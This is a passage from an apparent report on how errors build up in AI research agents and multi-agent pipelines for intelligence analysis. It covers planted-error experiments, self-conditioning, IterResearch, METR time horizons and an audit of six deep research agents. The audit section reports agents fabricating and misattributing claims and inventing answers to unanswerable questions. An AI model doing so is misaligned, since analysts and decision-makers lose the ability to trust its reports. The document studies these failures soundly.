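A common remedy is to add a reviewing agent at the end. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested how well such a reviewer detects errors with and without access to the source. In the chain it tested, a researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes, a writer produces a narrative and a reviewer checks the text for consistency. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers just after the first step.

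In one example, the researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, which the writer attributes to supply chain problems. The reviewer approves the report because its reasoning is sound, so the error reaches the conclusion even though each agent did its own job properly.

The researchers then tried to find the planted errors in each agent's output with two checkers. GPT-4o had no source to check against, so it had to rely on what looked suspicious. A simple program compared the numbers with the evidence and the correct figures.

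| Output checked | GPT-4o without the source | Program with the correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Both checkers found fewer errors as agents turned the raw figures into calculations and prose. Part of this drop may be harmless, because later agents sometimes leave out a wrong figure, so the error is no longer there to find. In another version of the chain, with no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors remained in the final report.

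Even without the source, a stronger model can catch more errors. The best model tested, Qwen3.5, caught 87.0% of those in the researcher's output. Most of the errors that models missed were plausible. The models caught 71 to 98% of the wrong percentages, which often looked absurd, but only 49 to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. A checker without the source can detect a contradiction, a bad calculation or an unlikely number, but not a believable number that differs from the one in the filing.

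The same applies to an assessment that names hacking groups from a model's memory. The groups sound real and the targets are sensible, so a reviewer who sees only the finished text has no reason to object. If the reviewer also has the collected articles, they can search them for the names.

### Where to put the check

Singh and Pawar also tested where to put the program. A check at every handoff left 16.2% of the planted errors in place, while a check only at the end left 58.4%, barely fewer than no check at all. The comparison puts the final check at a disadvantage, though, because no later agent could correct the errors it flagged, whereas a real organisation could send the report back.

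The more useful finding is that the first handoff matters most. The check there caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar estimate survival by multiplying the share of errors that escape each check:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%

This estimate is lower than the measured 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap to differences in how the agents wrote numbers, such as rounding. But the multiplication also assumes that each check catches errors independently of the others. In practice, the later checks mostly found errors that the first had already caught, so adding more checks of the same kind would catch few additional errors.

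The checks also left gaps in the report. In about a third of the cases they caught, the wrong number disappeared but the right one never replaced it. The program also had the correct figures for every question. An intelligence team has no such answer key, so these results are closer to a best case. A team could still check extracted facts against the original documents before any agent interprets them.

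### When several agents agree

Agents can also work side by side and compare answers. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how they may correct one another or repeat a false claim until all of them accept it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that agreement is especially weak evidence when the agents use the same underlying model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Models also tend to shift towards whatever the other agents seem to believe. If five copies of one model name the same hacking group, their agreement is therefore closer to evidence from one source than from five independent sources.

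This limits what analyst agents like Dimyanoglu's can achieve by challenging each other. If they share a model, an agent assigned to refute a claim will probably recall the same groups as the agent that proposed it.

How the team is arranged also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. On web research, the closest of these to intelligence work, agents that worked separately and had their answers joined did 35% worse than a single agent. Agents that debated did 9% better than a single agent, and a team with a coordinator did about the same.

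The study also reports that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues compared the rates of failed tasks directly, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

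## How errors build up when an agent works from its own output

An agent that works for many passes has many chances to make a mistake. It also reads its own notes at the start of each pass, so it can mislead itself much as one agent in a team can mislead the next. How quickly its work becomes unreliable depends partly on how often it makes mistakes and partly on what it keeps in those notes.

### The compounding formula

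Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and a single failure ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then p multiplied by itself n times:

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. An agent that gets 99.9% right would complete it about 90% of the time. The two agents would be hard to tell apart on a single step, even though the second is more than twice as likely to complete the whole task.

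Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s, where ln is the natural logarithm:

number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps for the agent with 99% accuracy and 693 for the one with 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the achievable task ten times longer, so a gain that looks tiny on short tasks can matter a great deal on long ones. High reliability is much more demanding, since an agent that completes 100 steps 99% of the time can make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

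Real agents depart from this formula in several ways. For example, they can correct mistakes. If the agent with 99% accuracy corrected half its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 61%. Some steps are also redundant. If three documents give the same date, misreading one may do no harm.

Errors may also depend on one another. An agent that misunderstands the question may get nearly every step wrong. When errors are concentrated in a few runs, more runs are error-free than the formula predicts from the average error rate. But an early mistake could also make later ones more likely, so a run that starts to go wrong would get steadily worse.

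### A running total with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues tested that last possibility. They suspected that models fail at long tasks more because they make mistakes in carrying out a plan than because they can't reason, so they designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one or more of the words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the total is 57. The next turn gives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which brings the total to −39.

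The first experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy would have been at most about 95.5% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy. The models were almost perfect over long runs when they only looked up values or only added pairs of numbers. They made errors when they had to do both while keeping a running total.

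The decline had two likely causes. The context gets longer with every turn, and it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted only new mistakes, so a turn was correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong.

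Even with no errors in the history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong totals. A model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that this happens because models learn largely by predicting how a text continues, and a long list of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another wrong answer.

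Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely, is different from error propagation, in which a later step builds on an earlier false claim. A model that correctly adds 5 to a wrong total has propagated an error without making a new one. Likewise, an agent might reason correctly from a date that it misread in its first pass, but self-conditioning would make it more likely to misread the next date too. Self-conditioning can't begin until the first error, so it doesn't change the chance of a run with no errors, but it could leave an assessment with ten bad claims instead of one.

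The evidence from more realistic agents is thinner. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks, looking for cases where an agent kept repeating a mistake or misjudged its progress because of its earlier output. They estimated that such cases made up about 20% of failures on GAIA, where agents answer questions using the web and other tools. The share was 33% for a simulated shopping site and 48% for household chores in a text game. These estimates rest on the team's own judgment, and without a comparison run on a corrected history, they cannot show that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

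### What reduces self-conditioning

The researchers tried several possible remedies on the running-total task:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger model | More turns before the first mistake, and almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 with a correct history, but still self-conditioned |
| Reasoning before each answer, in a model trained to do so | Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong |
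| Asking an ordinary model to think step by step | Still self-conditioned |
| Asking the model to check its previous total first | Mixed: an early gain for Gemma3, almost none for Qwen3 reasoning models |
| Majority vote among several answers | Small gain |
| Showing the model only the most recent turns | Large gain |

The result for reasoning models is the most encouraging, although it comes only from the Qwen3 family. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, which may weaken the models' tendency to continue a pattern. The system also removed their reasoning from the history after each turn, so they reasoned afresh each time. Their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers, which suggests they worked from the dictionary and the listed words instead. An agent working on a dossier can do the same only if it still has the original documents.

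Reasoning also helped models do more in a single turn. Without reasoning first, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six values. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced both.

Self-checking failed for practical reasons. Gemma3's checks used so much text that the model ran out of context sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models often failed at the check itself, sometimes because of arithmetic mistakes. Majority voting probably helped so little because every vote came from the same model reading the same flawed history.

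### A model that loses count

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) uses a similar task to find which part of a model's work fails first. The model receives 400 records, one at a time. For each, it writes how many records it has seen so far, copies a code and adds two numbers. If the code has appeared before, it must instead mark the record as a duplicate. Serval ran the task 20 times with Qwen3-8B, a small model, without reasoning.

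Left alone, the model never lost count in 8,000 steps, but it got worse at spotting duplicates. The chance of a first mistake of this kind rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. Some of these mistakes were missed repeats of codes from 150 or more records earlier. In others, the model marked a new code as a duplicate, which happened once in 3,860 new records in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 in the second.

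An agent with this weakness might dismiss a new intelligence report as a repeat of an old one, or count an old report twice. Real reports are harder to match than codes because two accounts of one event rarely use the same words.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The model now lost count in all 20 runs, while its copying and adding showed no clear change. Inserting a list of the codes it had already seen reduced its mistakes with duplicates but also made it lose count in every run. Search results are inserted text too, so a designer who adds material to help with one part of an agent's job needs to check whether the agent gets worse at the other parts.

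In another test, Serval changed the count in one of the model's own answers to 10 more than the true number. About 20 steps later, all 20 runs still had the wrong count. When a reminder of the correct count came before each new record, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

A harder version combined irrelevant text with different kinds of reminder, over 200 records:

| Text before each record | Runs in which the model lost count |
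|---|---|
| Irrelevant text only | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and the correct count | 0 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral sentence of the same length | 19 of 20 |

A single reminder after the first mistake worked less well. Of 15 runs in which the model lost count, eight recovered for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again.

The planted count shows error propagation, because the model was following its instructions when it added one to the previous number. The reminders worked because a program outside the model had the right answer. An intelligence agent has no such program to check whether a claim is true, but a system could at least show it the original passage again. Serval's results come from one small model on an artificial task, and a model that reasons first might do better.

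### When an agent can afford to forget

Showing a model only its most recent turns works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Once the model has added "alarm", it never has to look at that word again. The method also hides old mistakes from the model, although it can't repair a total that is already wrong.

A dossier is different because a report's importance may become clear only later. In the training exercise *Sign of the Crescent*, radioactive traces in a storage unit help explain why a ship bound for Boston is dangerous. An agent that read about the storage unit first might see no reason to keep that report, and would then be unable to connect the traces to the ship when it read about the ship later.

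Analysts also need to know where a conclusion came from. If an informant turns out to be a fabricator, someone has to find every judgment that relied on him. An agent that has kept its conclusions but discarded the reports can't do this. It also can't determine whether four similar statements in its notes came from four sources or one.

Keeping everything eventually fills the context, and Serval found that irrelevant text can disrupt a task that the model otherwise does perfectly. Many designers therefore try having the agent keep a summary and discard the rest.

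### How IterResearch rebuilds its notes

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, describe an agent of this kind, developed at Renmin University of China and the technology company Alibaba. It keeps a working report, which it rewrites in every round. At the start of a round, the model's context contains only the question, the current report, its last action and the result of that action. Each round then has four steps:

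1. The model reasons about what it has and what it still needs.
2. It writes a new version of the report, adding whatever it considers useful from the latest result.
3. It chooses an action. It can search the web or Google Scholar, open a page, run a short program, or give its final answer.
4. If it has not answered, the system carries out the action and builds a new context from the question, the new report, the action and its result. It discards everything else.

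The context therefore stays about the same size however long the agent works, whereas an agent that keeps every result eventually fills its context.

When IterResearch opens a web page, a second model summarises the page according to the agent's stated goal. The agent then condenses that summary into its report. The second model can therefore drop a detail before the main model has a chance to assess its relevance.

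The agent learns partly through reinforcement learning. Each step in a run that ends in a correct answer earns a reward, which shrinks slightly with every further step the agent takes to reach that answer. For the third step of a successful run, the reward is 0.99 if the run lasts five steps and about 0.92 if it lasts twenty. This discourages aimless searching, and Chen and colleagues count repeated searches for similar information as waste. In intelligence work, however, a second search may be the only way to check whether an independent source confirms a claim. The training also gives no direct reward for an accurate working report, so a false statement in the report is not penalized if the final answer is still right.

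### Results against agents that keep everything

To test the design, Chen and colleagues trained a second agent on the same data but had it keep its whole history. They allowed it a context of 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), compared with 40,000 for IterResearch.

| Benchmark | Keeps everything | Rebuilds its report |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web) | 25.4% | 37.3% |
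| GAIA (questions that need the web and other tools) | 62.1% | 72.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 18.7% | 28.8% |
| SEAL-0 (questions with conflicting or unhelpful search results) | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average of all six benchmarks | 36.5% | 49.1% |

IterResearch did better on every benchmark. Its largest gain came on SEAL-0, the benchmark most like intelligence work because its search results conflict. The smaller context may not explain all of the improvement, though. When the researchers trained the other agent on some of IterResearch's runs, its average score rose to 41.9%, even though it still kept everything in its context. Those runs may have taught it better search habits.

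A test without any training gives cleaner evidence. The researchers used two existing models to compare the IterResearch method with ReAct, a standard method in which the agent keeps its history. On BrowseComp, IterResearch scored 12.7 percentage points higher with OpenAI's o3 and 19.2 points higher with DeepSeek-V3.1.

The agent also improved when it was allowed more rounds. Chen and colleagues raised the maximum from 2 to 2,048 on 200 BrowseComp questions. The paper gives two sets of results, a rise from 3.5% to 42.5% in one place and from 5.5% to 50.1% in another, but the improvement is large in both. At the highest limit, the agent used only about 80 rounds on average. Under the compounding formula, an agent should become less reliable as it takes more steps. Here, the extra chances to find the answer outweighed the extra chances to make a mistake.

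These scores date from 2025, and models have improved greatly since, so the scores no longer show how well the best agents do on these benchmarks. The comparison between the two methods is probably less outdated, although a newer model that handles long contexts well might gain less from discarding its history.

### What happens to a false claim in the report

Chen and colleagues argue that early errors can't pass directly into later decisions because the model must first select them for the report, which they describe as containing only validated findings. But no separate step validates these findings. The same model reads each search result, interprets it, and writes the finding into the report.

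An invented example shows how this could go wrong. The question is who owned a warehouse on the day it burned down.

| Round | What the model receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | Searches for the warehouse |
| 2 | The question and an article saying that Orion owned the warehouse in 2019 and later sold it | Writes "Orion owned the warehouse" and searches for Orion |
| 3 | The question, the report and news about Orion's debts | Adds "Orion was in financial trouble" |

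The model has only one round to read the article correctly. By round 3 the article and its mention of the sale are gone, and nothing left in the report contradicts the model's claim. The mistake has also changed what the agent looks for, so it finds more and more about Orion, including debts that suggest a motive for arson. None of this is evidence that Orion still owned the building, but the report may look more convincing as it grows.

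The agent could still recover by finding a later article about the sale and correcting the report, or by dropping the claim during a rewrite. Unlike Serval's model, an agent that searches the web receives new outside information in every round, so it has a better chance of noticing a contradiction. But rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain. In Cao and Dou's experiment, where each agent saw only the previous summary, the agents added unsupported details as they passed a claim along. A single agent working from its own report is in a similar position, except that it also has the latest search result.

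When an agent keeps its whole history, a wrong claim stays in the context and may lead to further errors, but the article that would correct it stays there too. Rebuilding the report instead removes many irrelevant details and abandoned ideas, but makes the remaining errors harder to check.

Benchmark scores can't show how serious this is, because they measure only the final answer. An agent could write several false statements in its report and still end with the right name. A better test would plant a false sentence in the working report, as Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals, and count how often it is still there when the agent gives its final answer.

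A system could also store the original documents outside the context and attach a document number to each claim in the report. The agent or a human analyst could then reopen the warehouse article and catch the misreading.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models handle long tasks of a more practical kind. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve showing how success falls as the human time rises, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

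The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. These measurements are based on a 50% success rate, which is far too low for an assessment that could lead to a military strike.

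The compounding formula gives a rough way to convert a 50% horizon to a higher success rate. If the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human work that a task requires, then:

horizon at success rate s = 50% horizon × ln(s) ÷ ln(0.5)

For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a horizon of about 23 minutes (27 hours × 0.0145) at a 99% success rate.

| Success rate | Horizon, assuming a constant failure rate |
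|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

The constant failure rate is an untested assumption for today's models, and it did not fit GPT-5 well. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 44 minutes. If today's models followed the same shape of curve as GPT-5, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only about six minutes at 99%.

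METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures did not look like random slips that build up over time. Repeating a run would not help with a task that the model always fails. Knowing which kinds of task an agent can do may therefore matter more to an agency than knowing the agent's average success rate.

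METR does not publish 99% horizons. To do so, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Converting a long horizon into a short one is also a problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The 23-minute estimate falls within that range, so it is not a precise limit.

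The 50% figures are uncertain too, because they depend on how long people take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

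METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Models do worse on messier work. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. According to Faisal, METR's staff found none of the models' designs good enough to use.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines agents working on the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares this kind of internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The two kinds of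 task differ too much for these ratios to correct METR's numbers, but the ratios are a good reason not to apply a software horizon directly to intelligence analysis.

METR does not treat work as one long task if many people or agents could easily divide it among themselves, as with finding a few facts in a huge collection of text. Searching 10,000 intercepts for a name is therefore many short tasks, and a mistake in one need not affect the others. Tracing a rumour back to its origin is a long task because each source determines where to look next, so a mistake at any point can send the agent to the wrong source.

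## An audit of six research agents, from first search to final report

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) audited six deep research agents: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's deep research, Perplexity, Alibaba's Qwen, xAI's Grok and an open-source agent from Salesforce. Most benchmarks score only the final answer, but this audit checked each agent's trajectory, the full record of its passes from the first plan to the final report.

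The researchers identify the five commercial products by their 2025 launch pages, not by model version. Grok's page announces Grok 3, and the Salesforce agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The results therefore describe an earlier generation of products.

The commercial agents lacked affordable programmatic access and structured logs, so the researchers rebuilt each trajectory from what the web interface displayed and compared it with the original page. The audit therefore covers only the parts of each agent's work that its company chose to show. The researchers could not score Grok's planning from its record.

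### Splitting the record into pieces

A language model divides each trajectory into units that can be checked one at a time. It splits the user's question into restrictions, the agent's plans into actions, and the agent's summaries into claims. A second prompt then corrects the split.

For example, a statement that a company's careers page lists a job in Menlo Park and Seattle becomes two claims, because one could be true and the other false. An instruction to search for issues "that have the specified label" stays whole, because removing the condition would change the search.

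The model also discards speculative statements, such as those containing "might" or "likely". This makes fact-checking easier but leaves a large gap for intelligence work, where analysts follow Directive 203 in expressing their judgments in such words. If a report said that a country was likely to test a missile, the audit would drop that judgment and check only the facts around it.

### Four kinds of error

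*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by the part of the agent's work that went wrong: reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication. Zhan and colleagues use four categories that depend more on comparisons an outsider can make, such as between a claim and its source.

A grounding error is a claim that its sources do not support:

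grounding error rate = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) ÷ all claims

To check a claim in the final report, the evaluator first searches the documents cited for it. For a claim made earlier in the run, it searches everything the agent retrieved. It splits the documents into blocks of 15 sentences and selects up to five that seem relevant. A small model then judges whether any block supports the claim. If that model is less than 99% confident that one does, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides.

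When the cited documents do not support a claim, the evaluator searches the rest of the retrieved material. It labels the claim a misattribution if it finds support there and a fabrication if it does not. The evaluator checks claims from the middle of a run a second time, because they may be reasonable reflections on earlier findings or common knowledge.

A "fabricated" claim in this sense may still be true, for example if a model correctly names a hacking group from memory. The audit would also pass a false claim copied accurately from Curveball's reports. A clean audit would therefore provide only part of the evidence needed before deployment.

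An intent error is a failure to do what the user asked. The agent may search for something irrelevant, or ignore a restriction, such as "full-time" in a request for job openings:

intent error score = (irrelevant actions ÷ all actions) + (neglected restrictions ÷ all restrictions)

A propagation error is an action that builds on an earlier fabricated or misattributed claim. The search for news about Orion, the supposed owner in the earlier warehouse example, would be a propagation error.

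propagation error rate = actions built on earlier errors ÷ all actions

The last category, noise-induced error, covers useful evidence that the agent retrieved and then neglected. The evaluator groups passages with similar meanings into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the question. A cluster counts as used if at least one of its passages supports something the agent wrote. Each ignored cluster receives a penalty:

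penalty = number of passages × number of lower-ranked clusters used ÷ rank

The final score is the total penalty divided by roughly the worst total possible. Suppose there are four clusters of three passages each, and the agent uses the second and fourth. Ignoring the first adds a penalty of 3 × 2 ÷ 1 = 6, and ignoring the third adds 3 × 1 ÷ 3 = 1, for a total of 7. The worst total, from ignoring the top two, would have been 9, so the score is 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78. The score is an index, not the percentage of evidence ignored.

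The penalty grows with the size of the cluster, so an agent that misses a point made in only one passage loses little. But an intelligence agency might care most about that passage, for instance if it comes from the only report that contradicts the others.

### Checking the evaluator

The claim checker agreed with the accepted answers on 95.2% of the claims in FEVER, which are checked against Wikipedia, and 87.3% of the scientific claims in SciFact-Open. With error rates of about 5% and 13%, it cannot precisely measure a fabrication rate of 10%, and differences of one or two percentage points between agents mean little.

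No standard test exists for the other parts of the evaluator, so two people independently labelled 20 trajectories containing about 8,800 units. Their agreement was high (0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), and they settled the remaining differences by discussion. The researchers then used these labels to improve the evaluator over three rounds, until it reached the top level of their scale. Because they tuned it on those same labels, this result is weaker evidence than success on fresh trajectories would be.

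### Questions chosen to provoke errors

The audit used a set of 100 questions called DeepHalluBench. The researchers began with 322 candidates from three existing benchmarks and ran two other open-source agents on all of them. From each benchmark, they kept the 25 questions on which those agents made the most errors. The audit is therefore a stress test, and its results are weak evidence of how often the agents err on ordinary questions.

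Candidate questions about geography and environment were the most likely to be selected for the stress test, at 75%, while those about science, technology and leisure were less likely. Zhan and colleagues suggest that agents struggle with obscure subjects because good sources are harder to find. If so, the stress test may be closer to intelligence work than one would expect from how its questions were selected.

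The researchers made each of the other 25 questions by changing one detail in a solvable question so that no answer fitted. One original asked about a town where a mason had carved the badge of a ship that sank on Easter Sunday. In the altered version, the ship sank on Halloween. Another alteration changed the number of stone foundations noted in an inspection report from five to fifty. The researchers spent about half an hour confirming that each altered question had no answer.

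### Fabricated and misattributed claims

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected evidence (index) | Neglected restrictions | Actions built on earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
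| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

The first two columns add up to 22 or 23% for Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen, 28% for Grok and 32% for Salesforce. The first four agents had nearly the same share of badly grounded claims and differed mainly in how those claims went wrong. These totals include claims from the middle of a run as well as those in the final report.

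A misattributed claim may be accurate, and another document in the collection may support it, but a reader who follows the citation will not find that support. In an intelligence report, the claim could also acquire the wrong source's grade, so that a rumour from an unreliable informant appears under a trusted one's name. *DeepTRACE*, another audit framework, checks for this kind of fault by recording which sources each statement cites and which sources support it.

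Other researchers have also found many bad citations. The Decoder describes a study of 13 research agents by phone maker Oppo's AI team. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the best citation accuracy, but only about 66% of its citations were correct.

Salesforce's agent neglected the least evidence, perhaps because it retrieved less, and it left out more than a quarter of the user's restrictions. OpenAI's agent covered the restrictions best but had the second-highest fabrication rate. Depending on the agent, only 0.4 to 3.9% of actions were irrelevant, so the agents were much more likely to leave a task incomplete than to do the wrong one.

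### Answering the unanswerable

Half of the 100 questions required a short exact answer or a refusal. Of these 50, 25 had an answer and 25 did not, and the table counts refusals separately for each group. The middle column is calculated from each agent's overall refusal rate. It is approximate because the researchers ran every question twice, counted it as correct if either run was correct, and got different outcomes on up to three questions per agent.

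| Agent | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Grok | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Gemini and Grok almost always answered the impossible questions. Salesforce and Qwen usually refused them, but neither got any of the answerable questions right. Zhan and colleagues conclude that only OpenAI and Perplexity could distinguish the two kinds of question. The counts support this only weakly, because Perplexity refused more of the answerable questions than of the impossible ones. Salesforce refused both at the same rate, so its refusals seem unrelated to whether an answer existed.

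Salesforce nevertheless had the highest overall accuracy, at 40%. A program that refused every question would have scored higher, at 50%. Abstention scores are therefore misleading unless they are reported with scores on answerable questions.

Intelligence customers can easily ask a question that contains an error, such as a wrong date. An agent that answers anyway may pick a person or event that fits most of the description without mentioning the mismatch, while an agent that refuses gives the customer no useful information. For the altered ship question, a good analyst would reply that no ship meets every condition, but that one ship, which sank on Easter Sunday, meets all but one.

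Newer models may be much better at avoiding invented answers. AIMultiple tested models on 204 trap questions about articles placed inside very long texts. Claude Fable 5 answered all of them correctly, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini answered 28% correctly when the articles were near the end. The models in that test were given the text, but a research agent also has to decide whether an answer is missing because it doesn't exist or because the agent hasn't searched well enough.

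### The "domino effect" and the 2% figure

In the audit's table, fewer than 2% of actions built on an earlier error. Yet Zhan and colleagues describe a strong "domino effect" in which one error leads to others, and Lin and colleagues likewise warn that agents' errors can spread and accumulate over many steps.

The two findings use different measures. The propagation rate is the share of all actions in a run, such as searches, that follow from a fabrication. The domino analysis covers the errors themselves and also links one claim to another. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and makes 500 claims, of which 60 are fabricated. If one search follows from a fabrication, the propagation rate is 1%. It would still be 1% if 40 of the fabricated claims followed from the other 20.

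Agents can therefore repeat and extend a false claim in their notes, even though it rarely changes what they search for. That is better than a run of misdirected searches, but the false claim can still reach the report. The 2% figure may also be too low, because the model that judges each action is given only a selection of earlier findings and could miss a connection.

The links between claims are uncertain too. The evaluator connects two false claims when the first logically implies the second. This would happen if the agent reasoned from one to the other, but also if it restated the first claim in its final report or drew both from the same false memory. The method also cannot distinguish reasoning based on an earlier error from self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make new ones more likely. Showing that the first claim caused the second would require rerunning the agent with the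 first claim corrected.

### When the errors began

For the domino analysis, the researchers divided each run by Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce into three equal stages. They could not include the other agents, which did not show enough of their intermediate work. In Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of source errors (errors that led to others) came in the first stage. Salesforce had fewer early source errors, and more than 40% of its errors came in the last stage.

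Much of the pattern behind the 57% figure could arise by chance, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that early mistakes are especially harmful. The earlier an error occurs in a run, the more later errors it can be linked to. If errors occurred evenly throughout a run and were linked in random pairs, the earlier error would fall in the first third of the run in about 56% of pairs, or 1 − (2/3)².

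A separate analysis gives better reason to check early summaries. For the questions with short answers, a language model reviewed each failed run to find the earliest uncorrected error that led to the wrong result. For most agents, this error was most often a fabricated claim in a summary written during the search. This fits Singh and Pawar's finding that a check at the first handoff caught most of the errors they had planted, although the diagnosis here depends on a model's judgment.

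In some failed runs, the evaluator found no error before the final answer. In these cases, Salesforce's agent tended to refuse to answer, while the commercial agents often made up an answer. Because those fabrications first appeared in the report, checking every intermediate summary would not have prevented them.

### Early evidence and rare evidence

The agents used more of the passages they found early in a run than of those they found later. They neglected useful evidence more often in the later stages, even when the search results had become more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this an "anchor effect" and suggest that agents may overlook better information once early findings fill their context.

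Part of this effect may be harmless, since later searches may confirm facts the agent already has, giving it less reason to use their results. The effect was also modest in Salesforce's agent, the only one for which the paper gives a figure. About 39% of the evidence it used came from the first third of the run, compared with the 33% expected from an even spread.

Even a modest preference for early evidence could matter in intelligence work, where the order in which an agent finds documents has nothing to do with their importance. A notice that an informant is a fabricator might turn up in the final search, after the agent has written several pages based on the informant's stories.

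The agents were also more likely to use information that appeared several times. The clusters Gemini used contained an average of 4.0 passages, while those it ignored contained 2.5. Large clusters might have been more relevant, so the researchers repeated the comparison within the most relevant quarter of clusters, matching those with almost equal relevance scores. All six systems were still more likely to ignore small clusters.

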